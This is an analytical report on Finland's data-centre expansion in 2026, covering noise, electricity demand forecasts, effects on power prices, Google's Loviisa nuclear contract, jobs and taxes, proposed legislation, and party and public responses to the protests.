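The American cases apply only in part to Finland. Residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, are suing Microsoft over a low hum that they say is lowering the value of their homes (Freedman, 2026, *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances*). Outi Ampuja, who has studied noise at the University of Helsinki for more than 20 years, is not very worried about the same happening in Finland. She says large Finnish projects must cover noise in their environmental impact assessments and reduce it if it would exceed the guidelines (Uusitalo and Kiuttu, 2026, *Datakeskuksen melu sai asukkaat tarttumaan oikeustoimiin Yhdysvalloissa*). She thinks the headaches and poor sleep that Americans report are signs of weak noise control and of centres built too close to homes.

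Finnish rules are also better suited to this kind of noise than American ones. Many American noise ordinances are designed for loud parties, and most complaints about data centres are unsuccessful, according to EESI, an environmental policy institute in Washington. Finland has national values, the addition for tonal sound, and separate night-time limits for low-frequency noise in bedrooms. American development is also on a larger scale. *What Research Says About the Public Health Dangers of Noise Pollution*, a draft paper by Coyle (2025), reports that Prince William County in Virginia alone had approved or was reviewing about 8 million square metres of data-centre buildings.

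Ireland is a more worrying comparison, because it is also an EU country with an environmental regulator. Its Environmental Protection Agency received a noise complaint about a data centre in Clondalkin, west Dublin, on 15 July, and 12 more after that, according to The Irish Times' *An unrelenting hum* (2026). One resident said that earplugs did not help and that he heard the hum nearly every night in the summer heat. The complaints don't establish how loud the hum was, and the agency was still investigating. But the summer timing is plausible, because chillers work hardest in hot weather, when people also have their windows open. Finnish summers are cooler, so the noise should be a problem on fewer nights there.

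The Finnish data-centre industry replies that the law protects people well, according to Cedar News. This is a fair answer for large, remote centres but less convincing for Koria, where the nearest home in the model would be less than 200 metres from the chillers, and for small centres, which, as Ampuja pointed out, don't necessarily need an environmental permit or an EIA. At Järvenpää's ratio of generators to servers, a centre with up to about 14 MW of computing equipment could stay below the permit threshold of 50 MW of fuel input.

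Small centres are the most likely to be near homes, because they can sell their waste heat to a town. The authorities can still demand a permit in individual cases, and the operator has to control noise with or without one. But without an environmental impact assessment (EIA), residents might not see any noise forecast before the centre starts operating.

Residents of Koria may soon be able to check such a forecast themselves. Another data centre was already under construction next to Hyperco's site when Vuorela and colleagues wrote their study, and they took its noise levels from a model as well. Once it is running, anyone with a good sound meter can compare the modelled levels with the real ones before Hyperco's 60 chillers add to the noise.

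## What would the data centres mean for electricity, bills and jobs?

If every project that already has a building permit goes ahead, data centres will use between an eighth and a fifth of Finland's electricity by the end of 2030. They use 2 to 3 per cent now. This growth would be far smaller than the tripling of consumption that one protest organiser has warned of, but it could raise the average price of electricity by about a tenth. The extra demand would be hardest to meet on cold days without wind. Most of the jobs would last only until construction ends.

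### What VTT forecast

These shares come from the VTT study that the Finnish Data Center Association (FDCA) published on 28 October 2026. VTT put the industry's capacity at about 450 MW in 2026 and expected it to reach 1,953 to 3,368 MW by 2030, according to Helsinki Times' *Data centres set to consume nearly a fifth of Finland's electricity* (2026). That is about 4.3 to 7.5 times the 2026 capacity, which Kallio (2026), in *Uudet luvut julki*, rounded to five- to sevenfold growth in four years.

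VTT estimated how much electricity the known projects with building permits would use if companies built all of them. The gap between the low and high figures presumably depends on how much of each campus the owners finish and fill by 2030. If VTT counted only projects with permits, its forecast leaves out Google's centres at Muhos and Otanmäki, whose environmental impact assessments are unfinished, so actual use could exceed the high figure.

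The association appears to have commissioned the study, and it benefits from large figures for investment and jobs. If anything, its involvement makes the electricity forecast more believable, because people already criticise the industry for its consumption, and a forecast of a fifth of the national supply could add to that criticism.

The table compares these capacities with Finland's current use of about 85 TWh a year.

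| | Capacity | Running flat out all year | Share of today's national use | Use that VTT expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 450 MW | 3.9 TWh | 5% | about 2 TWh |
| 2030, low | 1,953 MW | 17.1 TWh | 20% | 13 TWh |
| 2030, high | 3,368 MW | 29.5 TWh | 35% | 23 TWh |

Based on the 2 to 3 per cent share that Demokraatti reported, expected electricity use in 2026 is only about half of what the existing data centres could draw. For 2030, VTT's figures imply a bit more than three quarters.

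Actual use is lower partly because new centres fill up slowly and operators keep some power and cooling in reserve for breakdowns. Servers also use less electricity when they are less busy, and cooling them takes little in a Finnish winter. AI training keeps servers busier than ordinary web services do, which may be why VTT expects fuller use in 2030.

VTT's forecast of 12 to 19 per cent assumes that the rest of Finland will use more electricity too. The percentages imply a national total of about 108 to 121 TWh, so homes, heating and other industry would have to use 12 to 15 TWh more than they do now. If their use did not grow, the data centres' share would be about 14 to 22 per cent.

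### Other forecasts for 2030

Most earlier forecasts were much lower. In March, Statnett, which runs Norway's transmission grid and has no stake in the Finnish industry, expected Finnish data centres to use around 4 TWh in 2030, according to Argus' *Nordic data centres to support power demand growth* (2026). That forecast already looks too low, because the 450 MW of existing capacity reported by VTT could use nearly that much if it ran at full load all year.

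Metsähallitus cites the national roadmap's estimate that data centres would use 5 to 6 TWh of electricity in 2030, or 3 to 4 per cent of total consumption. Those percentages are right only if Finland uses about 150 TWh that year, which would require consumption to nearly double in a few years. The same 5 to 6 TWh would be 6 or 7 per cent of today's consumption.

Converge Digest's *Nebius, Microsoft and TikTok drive Finland's AI data center surge* cites forecasts of 1,500 MW by 2030, below even VTT's low figure. At the high end, Jukka Manner, a professor at Aalto University, thinks data centres could raise Finland's electricity consumption by 20 to 50 per cent by the end of the decade. The forecasts have risen as more projects have reached construction, so the newer ones deserve more weight.

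### Could Finland's consumption triple?

The organiser Sakari Bister told The Break—Down that the data centres could, "by some estimates", triple Finland's energy consumption. He presumably meant electricity consumption, since total energy use, which also includes fuel for cars and heating, is several times larger.

Tripling would take another 170 TWh a year. The table shows how much construction that would require if new centres ran at about 77 per cent of capacity, the average that VTT's figures imply.

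| What companies build | Capacity | Extra electricity a year | Rise in national consumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projects on Manner's June list with a decision or start date | 2,446 MW | 16 TWh | about 20% |
| What Fingrid counts as under construction | 5,000 MW | 34 TWh | about 40% |
| Everything on Manner's list | 7,777 MW | 52 TWh | about 60% |
| Enough to triple consumption | about 25,000 MW | 170 TWh | 200% |
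| Every enquiry, at the lower figure for Fingrid's total | 50,000 MW | 337 TWh | about 400% |

Companies would have to build more than three times as much as is on Manner's list. Google announced its four sites in September, after he made the list, but they could not plausibly be large enough to close that gap.

Bister's claim holds only if enquiries to Fingrid count as plans. These had reached 100,000 MW by August, six times Finland's peak consumption, according to *Datakeskuksiin hurjat 100 GW:n alustavat kyselyt, paljastaa Fingrid Vaasassa* (Kuikka, 2026). A quarter of that would be enough to triple consumption, but companies' enquiries are a poor guide to what they will build.

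A headline from the public broadcaster, Yle's *Suomeen rakenteilla 145 datakeskusta* (2026), said that just four of the planned centres would use more electricity than 2.2 million Finns. This is plausible if it refers to what people use at home, roughly 4 MWh each a year. The four centres would then use about 9 TWh a year, a combined average of about 1,000 MW. If the comparison included each person's share of the electricity used by offices and factories, the four centres would have to be several times larger. The headline also described all 145 centres as under construction, when most were still only planned.

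### How new demand raises the price

Finland buys most of its electricity through a wholesale market. For each period of the day, the exchange accepts the cheapest offers first, until it has enough electricity, and the last offer it accepts sets the price for everyone. Wind and nuclear plants are cheap to run, so the exchange accepts their offers first. When demand grows, it has to accept more expensive offers, and every buyer on that market pays the higher price for all of their electricity.

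The consulting firm AFRY modelled the effect of data centres on electricity prices for Veli-Matti Mattila, the government's rapporteur on data centres. In its scenario, data centres draw 2,500 MW in 2030, close to VTT's high figure for average use. Average prices would rise by about 10 per cent even if electricity production grows, according to EnergyMarketPrice's *The swift growth of data centers in Finland* (2025).

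The wholesale price averaged 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour between January 2025 and July 2026, according to Manner's figures. A 10% rise would add about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would add about €12 a year to the bill for a flat that uses 2,000 kWh, and about €110 for a house with electric heating that uses 18,000 kWh. The increase for the house would be higher in practice, because it uses most of its electricity in winter, when prices are highest. Customers with a fixed price would see no change until they renewed their contract.

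For the whole country, this comes to roughly €400 to 500 million a year. Much of that would go from electricity users to producers, including Fortum, which is just over half owned by the Finnish state. Manner told Yle that the data centres could weaken Finland's exports, presumably because the price of power affects how well paper mills, steelworks and chemical plants can compete with foreign rivals.

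AFRY's *Report on impacts of data centers on Finnish electricity market* defends the growth by arguing that higher prices also attract new production. Finland has good sites for cheap wind power, but developers have little reason to build there while demand is flat. The argument is sound over ten years but less reassuring over three, because prices have to rise before developers build the new plants.

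### Can new power plants keep up?

Fortum's chief executive, Markus Rauramo, thinks new electricity production could be ready in a couple of years, when the data centres should start operating. He said in Demokraatti's *Fortumin Rauramo iloitsee Googlen investoinnista* (2026) that a solar farm takes about a year and a half to build and a wind farm two and a half. In *Sähkön pitäisi riittää Suomessa datakeskuksille ainakin alkuun*, Saarela (2026) also expected enough electricity at first, with more production probably in place before companies build the largest centres.

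Rauramo's building times do not include permits, which can take years. Fortum aims to have 1,200 MW of Nordic wind and solar power ready to build by the end of 2028. A project that became ready only at the end of 2028 would start producing in mid-2030 if solar and in mid-2031 if wind. Other companies may be faster.

Matching VTT's 13 to 23 TWh with wind power would also take 6,000 to 11,000 MW of new turbines. This assumes they would produce 24 per cent of their capacity, as Finland's existing turbines did in the first part of 2026, when 9,405 MW of turbines produced an average of 2,241 MW. Adding 11,000 MW would more than double the country's wind power in four years.

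### Cold days without wind

Even that many turbines would not help much on a calm day. In Manner's data, wind output in 2026 peaked at 7,635 MW, but at its lowest it was slightly below zero, because idle turbines use a little electricity.

Finnish demand peaks at about 15,000 MW in very cold weather, often with little wind. Data centres draw power almost steadily, so 2,500 MW of them would add about a sixth to the peak. Finland already relies on Sweden to cover its shortfalls, but Manner says the connection is fully used and a new one would take six or seven years. During cold spells with little wind, very few offers are left on the power exchange. The highest price on Manner's chart was 82 cents per kilowatt-hour, 13 times the average.

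Data centres could make such days easier by using less electricity. In AFRY's scenario, cutting their demand by 20 per cent, or 500 MW, would make the worst price spikes much rarer. In a normal year, the average price would fall by more than €1 per megawatt-hour (0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour), saving electricity users €125 million. They would save more in a dry year, when the Nordic countries have less hydropower. These savings would offset only about a quarter of the estimated cost to consumers.

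It isn't clear that the operators would reduce their consumption when the grid is under strain. In May 2026 Manner asked one hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centres, whether it could do so. The company answered, "We don't have the incentive to do that."

The cost of the equipment explains why. Onzero's planned centre in Helsinki would cost about €33 million per megawatt. If the company had to earn that back over five years, it would need to bring in about €750 for each megawatt-hour it used, before paying for electricity or staff. The highest electricity price on Manner's chart was about €820 per megawatt-hour. An operator that switched off in that hour would therefore lose nearly as much as it saved. In a more typical expensive hour, it would lose far more than it saved.

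Operators could still move some work, such as training AI models, to another hour or country. They could also run their backup generators, which AFRY suggests could help the whole grid, though most burn diesel. Someone would have to pay or require them to do either. The national roadmap proposes a fossil-free flexibility scheme for this kind of shortage, according to Baltic News' *Finland sets out measures to attract data centres with high value added*. The roadmap also proposes allowing more wind power in eastern Finland, which would help a little on days when only the west is calm.

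The bill backed by more than 100 MPs would make data centres bring their own electricity production. That would help meet demand over the year as a whole, but whether it would help in a cold spell depends on the details. A company could buy enough wind power to match its yearly consumption and still draw all its power from the common grid on a calm January evening.

### What Google is buying from Loviisa

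Nuclear power doesn't have this problem, which is one reason why Google signed a long-term contract with Fortum for electricity from the Loviisa plant, on the south coast. Fortum's *Inside information* (2026) sets out the terms:

| | |
| --- | --- |
| Length | 22 years, starting in 2028 |
| Amount | A smaller share at first, then 50% of the plant's capacity from 2030 to 2049 |
| The plant today | About 10% of Finland's electricity and 580 employees |
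| Life extension | About €1 billion in total, to keep the plant running until 2050 |
| Still awaiting investment decisions | About €700 million |
| New capacity that the deal is expected to enable | 10 MW |
| Upgrade that Fortum had already planned | 38 MW, in 2028 |

Bister describes the deal as half the plant's output for the next two decades, which is roughly right. *Google invests $15bn in Finland and secures 500 MW power* (Cawley, 2026) puts Google's share at 500 MW. That would be about 4 TWh a year, twice what all of Finland's data centres use now.

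Fortum says the contract benefits every electricity user because Loviisa could not run beyond 2030 without the life-extension programme. Losing a tenth of the country's electricity production just as the data centres opened would be very expensive. World Nuclear News' *Google signs up for electricity from Finnish nuclear power plant* (2026) says the deal gives the upgrades and extension financial certainty.

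But Loviisa needs this programme, and Fortum might well have paid for it without Google. The remaining €700 million, spread over 20 years of production at about 8 TWh a year, comes to roughly €4 per megawatt-hour before interest. The average market price has been around €60. Fortum also has to pay for fuel, staff and maintenance, and prices could fall, so a guaranteed buyer is worth a lot to the company. It still seems unlikely that Fortum would have closed a working plant licensed until 2050 to avoid this expense.

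If Loviisa would have stayed open anyway, the deal adds only the 10 MW upgrade to Finland's supply, or about 0.08 TWh a year, while Google's new centres add far more to demand. The contract would still protect Google, but not other customers, from the price increases that data centres cause. Other large companies looking for a long-term contract would have half as much of Loviisa's output to bid for.

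The two companies have also agreed to explore new nuclear, renewable and storage projects together. These projects could bring much more electricity than the upgrade, but the agreement is a memorandum of understanding, with no stated amount of new production. The first step is for Fortum to operate Google's 94 MW battery next to the Kajaani centre. A battery like that can cover a few expensive hours, but not a cold spell that lasts for days.

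### Who pays for the grid?

A Finnish electricity bill also includes a network fee. A data centre pays for its own connection, but all customers pay for any strengthening of the wider grid through their network fees.

Data centres can raise or lower the fees Fingrid charges for using the transmission grid. Where the grid has spare capacity, a data centre brings in income at little extra cost, so everyone's fees could fall. If Fingrid has to build new lines, fees rise unless the new data centres use enough electricity for their payments to cover the expense. Transmission fees are only a small part of a household's bill, so either change would probably matter less than the wholesale price.

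The greater risk is that the data centres are never built. Bister expects the AI boom to collapse. If it does so after Fingrid has built power lines for the data centres, the remaining customers will pay for those lines for decades. The risk is smaller for lines that Fingrid also needs for other reasons, such as Harjulinja.

### How many jobs?

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Construction | Operation |
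| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VTT, 2026 | The industry's planned projects | 34,000–66,000 person-years, 2027–2030 | 3,500–6,000 permanent jobs in 2030 |
| FDCA, 2025 | The whole industry | 44,000 person-years, 2025–2030 | 9,900 person-years a year in 2030 |
| Google, 2026 | Its €13 billion investment | More than 37,000 jobs | "Thousands" |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Its own data centres | 12,650 jobs | 725 jobs |

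A person-year is one person working for one year, so VTT's construction figure is equivalent to about 8,500 to 16,500 people working throughout the four years. Finnish builders would welcome the work. Laine, writing for building-services contractors, said in her headline that the data centres would bring much-needed growth. Bister says unemployment is at a record high, which strengthens the case for the construction jobs because fewer of the workers would otherwise have had a job.

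Data centres would create few permanent jobs for the money invested. VTT's figures imply fewer than two jobs per megawatt and about €5 million of construction spending per job, excluding servers. Finland's forest industry directly employs roughly 40,000 people and uses somewhat less electricity than VTT's high forecast for data centres. If higher electricity prices eliminated a sixth of the forest industry's jobs, the loss would cancel out VTT's highest figure for permanent data centre jobs.

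FDCA's *Datakeskustoimialan potentiaali Suomessa* (2025) gave a much higher figure for 2030, although the association then expected far less capacity. The report counted total effects, which normally include jobs at suppliers and in the shops where employees spend their wages. VTT's figure seems to cover jobs at the data centres themselves.

Microsoft (2026) also uses the broad definition for its 725 operating jobs, so fewer than 725 people will work in its buildings. Wages for its construction jobs total €685 million, or about €54,000 per job. That is roughly one year's pay, which suggests that a "job" means a year of work. Google may have counted the same way. If so, its figure for its own investment exceeds VTT's low estimate for the entire industry.

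### Taxes

Construction would bring in tax revenue only while it lasts. FDCA expected it to raise €1.7 billion between 2025 and 2030, or about €280 million a year. If each person-year of work raised the same amount of tax, VTT's newer employment figures would give €1.3 to 2.6 billion.

Electricity tax may be worth more in the long run. A change from 1 July 2026 adds about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for data centres, according to Converge Digest. This would raise roughly €285 to 500 million a year if data centres used VTT's 13 to 23 TWh. The higher amount is about what AFRY's 10 per cent price rise would cost everyone else, so the state could in principle compensate them, though it is not obliged to.

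Data centres would pay property tax to the municipality. At a rate of 1 per cent, a data centre with a taxable value of €500 million would pay about €5 million a year, or around €550 per resident in a municipality the size of Muhos. However, the taxable value falls as the building ages, and the tax does not cover the servers because they are not real estate.

Data centres are likely to bring Finland little corporate tax. International groups often run a data centre through a local subsidiary that charges the rest of the group its costs plus a small margin. A subsidiary with costs of €100 million and a margin of 5 per cent would make a profit of €5 million and pay about €1 million in tax in Finland, however much the group earned from the servers. Kaarlo Liukkonen, a doctoral researcher, says in Aalto University's *Designs for a Cooler Planet* that non-European operators' profits leave the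 EU with the data. These operators use well over two-thirds of the 70 TWh he discusses.

### How much of the heat is useful?

The heat from VTT's 13 to 23 TWh would equal between a third and two-thirds of the about 35 TWh of heat that Finland's district-heating networks deliver in a year. Metsähallitus calls it an inexpensive source of heat for these networks.

Only a fraction of the waste heat will ever be used to heat buildings, because there is a surplus in summer and the northern sites are remote. Even in Helsinki, where the prospects are best, residents would not necessarily pay less. Finnish heat customers currently get no direct discount for waste heat, so any saving depends on what the heating company pays for the heat and whether it passes the difference on.

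Waste heat can also save some electricity. Many Finnish heating companies have installed electric boilers, which need about 1 TWh of electricity to produce 1 TWh of heat. A heat pump using warm water from a data centre needs perhaps a quarter of that. Companies mostly run the boilers when electricity is cheap, which reduces the saving, but on a cold, calm day a heat pump can keep a city warm with much less power than a boiler.

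## How have the government and the industry responded?

No minister seems to have replied directly to the people who marched on 7 November, and the industry doesn't appear to have answered the call for a freeze. Before the first protest in August, the government was already preparing stricter rules, mostly about who gets access to the electricity grid. Its main bill is running late and would probably not affect projects that already have a grid connection agreement. No party in Parliament appears to support a freeze.

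### Orpo's case for the investments

Attracting investment is the top priority of Prime Minister Petteri Orpo, who leads the centre-right National Coalition. He argues that the data economy is worth much more than companies' direct investment. The Break—Down put this view to the organiser Sakari Bister, who replied that a government focused on austerity was overhyping any investment it could get, and that most Finns want investment but "not at any cost".

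Orpo's argument depends on these wider effects, because the centres themselves will employ few people. There is some evidence of such effects in Hamina, where Google (2026) says its operations supported more than 600 Finnish subcontractors between 2023 and 2025, including Nokia and the telecoms companies DNA and Elisa. But we can't tell from the number of suppliers how much they earned, or whether they would have been busy anyway.

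The Left Alliance MP Timo Furuholm made a similar point as a criticism, saying there could be very few permanent jobs unless a broader data economy grows up around the centres (Demokraatti, *Vasemmistoliitosta varoitus*, 2026). Orpo seems to expect that economy to develop, while Furuholm wants the state to secure the benefit through taxes.

Orpo and Furuholm also disagree about electricity. On 1 September Orpo called Finland "a very attractive country" for data centres, but added that the government had to take the electricity supply into account. Nine days later Furuholm accused him of trusting the technology giants' assurances that there would be enough electricity. Furuholm's concern looks reasonable in light of VTT's October forecast.

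### What ministers said after Muhos and after the march

Ministers said little in public about the felling at Muhos. The clearest comment came in October, when Sari Multala, the environment and climate minister, who is also responsible for energy, warned about delays to the project, according to Leinonen.

Multala spoke about data centres again in late November, when the €4 billion plan for Herttoniemi surprised Helsinki's mayors. Cedar News reported that she expressed astonishment in Parliament and pointed out that the city is responsible for zoning and permits. The law does make the city responsible for these, but the marchers were objecting to this division of responsibility.

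Municipal leaders have noticed the mixed messages. Saksi interviewed some of them for his briefing *Datakeskukset eduskuntavaaleissa 2027*, and reports that some people in the state promote the investments while others want to be more selective. About a quarter of the leaders he interviewed hoped for national steering.

President Alexander Stubb, who is not part of the government, also spoke about data centres at Slush, a start-up event. Maria Ohisalo, a Green member of the European Parliament, criticised him in *Datakeskus, sinun(kin) takapihallesi?* (2026) and took him to mean that the benefits outweigh the harm.

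The day after the march, 凤凰网 correctly reported that the government was advancing legislation to restrain the industry, but the legislation had little to do with the march. *Datakeskuksia yritetään suitsia uusin keinoin, jottei sähkön hinta pomppaisi* (Rämö, 2026) had described new bills with the same purpose on 31 August, before Google announced its €13 billion investment.

### The measures, one by one

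| Measure | Who leads it | Stage in late autumn 2026 | Would it affect projects already begun? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full electricity tax for data centres | Ministry of Finance | In force since 1 July | Yes, once they use electricity |
| Priority rules for grid connections | Multala | Bill in preparation, behind schedule | Probably not if they have a connection agreement |
| Support for new fast-start power plants | Multala | In preparation | Only indirectly |
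| Cutting consumption by 30% in an emergency | Fingrid, the grid operator | Proposed | Depends on the final terms |
| Permits for foreign investors' projects | Probably the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, which runs the current screening | Draft law published by July | Probably only those that still need a decision |
| Data centres must secure new electricity production | Heikki Vestman, National Coalition MP | On its way to the Commerce Committee in June | Unclear |
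| Automatic environmental assessment from 50 MW | Ville Skinnari, Social Democrat MP | Submitted on 18 September | Probably not if they have their permits |

The last two are MPs' own bills. Vestman's has a much better chance because more than half of all MPs signed it, so the committee has to take it up. Committees rarely deal with bills that have less support. All unfinished bills, including the government's, lapse when the parliamentary term ends, as does the citizens' initiative.

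### The grid bill

The most important measure is a bill to amend the Electricity Market Act. Network companies currently have no legal basis for ranking one type of industrial customer ahead of another, according to *Government Prepares New Grid Connection Priority Rules* (2026), an alert from the Helsinki law firm Borenius. The bill would let them do so where applicants want more capacity than the grid has.

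The queue that critics complain about has already become less strict. Since June 2026, Fingrid and other network companies have generally considered how far a project has advanced, which should help a well-prepared factory compete with a speculative data centre.

Several features of the bill are public, though the final criteria are not:

- **Households.** One aim is to guarantee connection capacity for households, according to Nikula (2026), in *Sähkön riittävyyttä turvaava laki on viivästymässä aikataulusta*. This helps people who need a new connection. It does nothing directly for the bills of those who already have one.
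- **Location.** The rules could encourage large users to build closer to power plants. An editorial, Kaleva's *Kotitaloudet ovat pääsemässä ohituskaistalle sähköverkkoon* (2026), described this as steering industry north.
- **Data centres of 10 MW or more** would go to the back of the queue unless they generate power locally, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Finland strips big data centers of automatic grid priority*. The headline treats the change as done, but the law was still delayed in mid-November.

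EU law allows such a ranking only if the criteria are objective, transparent and non-discriminatory. A rule based on size or location should be fairly easy to defend, but one that applies only to data centres is riskier. Borenius, a firm that advises companies investing in such projects, argues that the law should treat all industries equally. It has an interest in this, but the legal point seems right.

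Steering data centres north could also serve some of the protesters' aims at the expense of others. It would reduce the need for long power lines like Harjulinja and ease the pressure on electricity supply in the south. But it would also make municipalities such as Muhos, Kajaani and Vaala, where Google has felled forest or plans to, more attractive to developers. The reported terms include nothing that would direct developers to old industrial land instead.

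The bill's biggest weakness is that it comes late. Borenius, citing Fingrid, reports that developers already have connection agreements for about 5,000 MW. VTT's high forecast for 2030 is only 3,368 MW, so companies could build everything in that forecast without new agreements. The priority rules would therefore mostly affect what companies build in the 2030s.

Multala's stated aim is also quite different from the protesters'. She wants to limit the rise in electricity prices, but she also says the rules should allow as much investment as the grid has capacity for. In August the government planned to present the bill "later this autumn". If it doesn't reach Parliament until the winter, MPs will have a few weeks to pass it before they break for the election.

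### Emergency cuts and reserve power

Fingrid has proposed that data centres should be able to cut their consumption by 30 per cent during a grid fault, a power shortage or another exceptional situation. If they were drawing 2,500 MW, that would free 750 MW, 50 per cent more than AFRY assumed in its model of flexible demand. The proposal would help prevent blackouts but do much less to lower bills, because it is for emergencies, while the savings in AFRY's model came from cutting consumption when prices were high.

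The planned support for power plants addresses the problem of cold, calm days more directly. Multala says companies have not built enough fast-starting plants that can run in any weather, so the state should help pay for them. The government had not said by late August which kinds of energy would qualify. If taxpayers cover the cost, they will be paying partly for reserve power that data centres have made more necessary.

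The Social Democrat MP Timo Harakka wants to put more of this burden on large users by adding a price threshold for households to the Electricity Market Act. As the market price approached this threshold, large users could be required to run emission-free backup power, according to Demokraatti's *Kansanedustaja vaatii sähkön hintaa suojaavaa lakimuutosta* (2026). The market sets prices about a day ahead, which would give companies time to prepare. Operators would first have to replace most of their diesel generators or change the fuel.

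Harakka made his proposal in early September, when he thought the known investments would raise Finland's electricity consumption by only about 5 per cent. VTT's forecast implies at least 13 per cent of today's consumption by 2030, which makes his plan more expensive but also more useful.

### Permits and environmental assessments

The draft law on foreign investors would require them to get a permit for data-centre projects, according to a story by the news agency STT that Kaleva published in July. The state could then block a foreign company's data centre, presumably on security grounds, but it probably could not do so to protect a forest.

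Skinnari's bill is closer to what the protesters want. It would require an environmental impact assessment for every data centre of 50 MW or more. According to Demokraatti's *Ville Skinnarilta aloite* (2026), he argued that Finland has to know the effects before construction "when one data centre can use as much electricity as a large city". He mentioned Kiveriö, a district of his home town, Lahti, where residents are very worried about a planned centre.

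The bill may change less than its threshold suggests. At the ratio of generators to servers planned in Järvenpää, a centre with about 65 to 85 MW of computing equipment already reaches the existing 300 MW assessment threshold for backup generators. The new rule would therefore mainly extend assessments to centres slightly below that size and to larger ones with fewer generators. It would not have saved the forest at Muhos, because that project already needed an assessment due to the area of forest to be felled.

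No ministry seems to have proposed heavier penalties specifically for data-centre developers. Environmental rules may instead come from the EU. The European Commission is consulting until 14 December on minimum environmental and energy-efficiency standards for data centres, according to *Kerro EU:lle*, a campaign page of the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament. Developers couldn't avoid EU-wide standards by moving to Sweden, as they could with Finnish ones. The standards will probably come too late for the centres now under construction.

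There is no major new Finnish proposal on waste heat. Google says the heat from its Hamina centre already covers 80 per cent of the local district-heating network's annual demand. EU law requires data centres above 1 MW to use their waste heat unless they can show that this isn't feasible. A remote forest site could probably qualify for that exception.

### What happened to the electricity tax?

On 1 July 2026, the electricity tax on data centres rose from 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour to the general rate of 2.24 cents. Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö VaVM 28/2025 vp* (2025), the Finance Committee's report on the change, put the extra revenue at €47 million a year.

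The government decided in spring 2025 to end the relief to help fill a gap in the budget, after it dropped a planned increase in value-added tax on sweets and chocolate, according to the parliamentary debate published by Eduskunta. Concern about data centres was not the reason for the decision.

MPs also heard in the Eduskunta debate that 3,000 MW of new data centres would add about €380 million a year to the cost of the relief. That is eight times what the state was giving up when it abolished the relief.

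Some MPs opposed the tax increase. In a formal dissent recorded by Eduskunta, they argued for keeping the low rate but tying it to energy efficiency, the use of waste heat and flexible consumption. This would have given companies a reason to choose sites where they could sell their waste heat, which the tax increase does not do. But it would have cost the state much more as the industry grew.

The National Coalition had doubts too. When the government sent the bill to Parliament, MTV Uutiset reported that ministers were preparing a new form of support to replace the relief. The National Coalition feared that without it Google would drop its plans for Kajaani and Muhos. On 1 September 2026 the government abandoned the replacement, which would have cost about €30 million a year, according to Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026). Finance Minister Riikka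 Purra, who leads the right-wing Finns Party, said that Finland did not need tax subsidies to attract data centres.

Google announced its €13 billion investment, which included both sites, eight days later. The company had probably made most of its decisions long before, perhaps expecting the support, but it went ahead after losing that support.

This largely confirms Bister's claim about the summer. In an interview published on 24 November, he told The Break—Down that "just three months ago" the government was considering tax reductions for data-centre investments. At that time the tax relief had already ended, but the government still planned to replace it with a new support scheme. His account also leaves out that the same government had raised the tax and then dropped the replacement scheme before anyone signed his initiative.

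### The parties before the 2027 election

Saksi's background research found that most parties accept data centres as part of Finland's economy and differ mainly over the conditions. The proposals so far fit that description well:

| Party | Role | Positions taken by its ministers, MPs or leaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Coalition | Government | Attract investment; rank grid applicants; Vestman wants centres to secure new electricity production |
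| Finns Party | Government | No special subsidies |
| Social Democrats | Opposition | EIA from 50 MW; protect households from price spikes |
| Centre Party | Opposition | Attract high-value centres and steer where they go |
| Left Alliance | Opposition | National strategy and an approval procedure; ban centres that mine cryptocurrency |
| Greens | Opposition | Ohisalo questions whether the benefits outweigh the harm |

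The government's two smaller parties, the Swedish People's Party and the Christian Democrats, don't seem to have set out separate positions. Several entries in the table are proposals by individual politicians, which their parties may not adopt.

The Centre Party is strong in rural areas that want the investment, and its MPs have supported data centres while calling for national steering. In May, months before Muhos became a scandal, Kontu, Mehtälä and colleagues (2026) asked the government to create incentives for "high-value" centres and develop permit rules that take account of the grid, the environment, landowners' rights and security. Support for national steering is therefore not limited to the protesters or the left.

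The Left Alliance is the party most critical of the data centres, but even its leader, Minja Koskela, wants to choose between projects rather than reject them all. The day after the October protest at Google's office, she said the centres must benefit Finns "or they aren't needed", according to Demokraatti's *Vasemmistoliiton Koskela* (2026). Her party colleague Hanna Sarkkinen had already told Parliament that data centres were welcome if society gained from their taxes and waste heat, according to Eduskunta.

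Another Left Alliance MP, Johannes Yrttiaho, asked whether the government was prepared for an AI bubble to burst. He cited a warning from the International Monetary Fund that a collapse in AI and data-centre shares could threaten the world economy. Tiedonantaja's *Vasemmistoliiton Yrttiaholta välikysymys datakeskuksista* (2026) describes this as a written question, which a minister only has to answer, although its headline calls it an interpellation, which would have led to a confidence vote.

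### What do Finns think?

A poll published by the rural newspaper Maaseudun Tulevaisuus on 12 June 2026 found that a majority of Finns wanted legal limits on building data centres. *MT-kysely* (Tuominen, 2026) reported that Left Alliance supporters were the most in favour of limits and that people in rural areas were more favourable to data centres. The rural result is consistent with the support for Google in Vaala.

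The poll came out three months before Google's announcement and the news from Muhos, so the protests did not create this support for limits, though it may well have grown since. But "limits" could mean anything from stricter rules on where to build to a national cap, and people who want limits may still oppose a freeze. Nobody seems to have published a poll on a freeze, or any national poll on data centres taken since the felling became news.

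### The industry's reply

Neither the Finnish Data Center Association (FDCA) nor the Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK) appears to have publicly answered the call for a freeze. The FDCA published VTT's study ten days before the march, but not in response to it. Microsoft commented on the protest at its Amsterdam site, but its comment was more about trespassing and public order than Finnish policy. The other operators in Finland seem not to have commented.

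Business representatives have spoken more openly about the government's own plans. In July they feared that the permit procedure would drive foreign investors away. In August, Borenius argued that even vague talk of new rules makes it harder to plan a project that takes years to develop.

There is little sign yet of investors leaving, though the warning about uncertainty is reasonable. Google made its largest European commitment after the tax increase and the government's decision to drop the replacement support, and about two weeks after Borenius described Multala's plan for priority rules. A company that had not yet spent money in Finland might react differently.

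### How much of what the protesters want is the government doing?

The table compares the government's measures with the marchers' demands, as Tiedonantaja reported them.

| Demand | Government's response | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze until the rules are in order | None; its plans aim to fit in more investment | No |
| National coordination of permits | Screening of foreign investors only | Barely |
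| Cap on the total | None, though grid capacity sets a practical limit | No |
| Heavy sanctions for environmental damage | No specific proposal | No |
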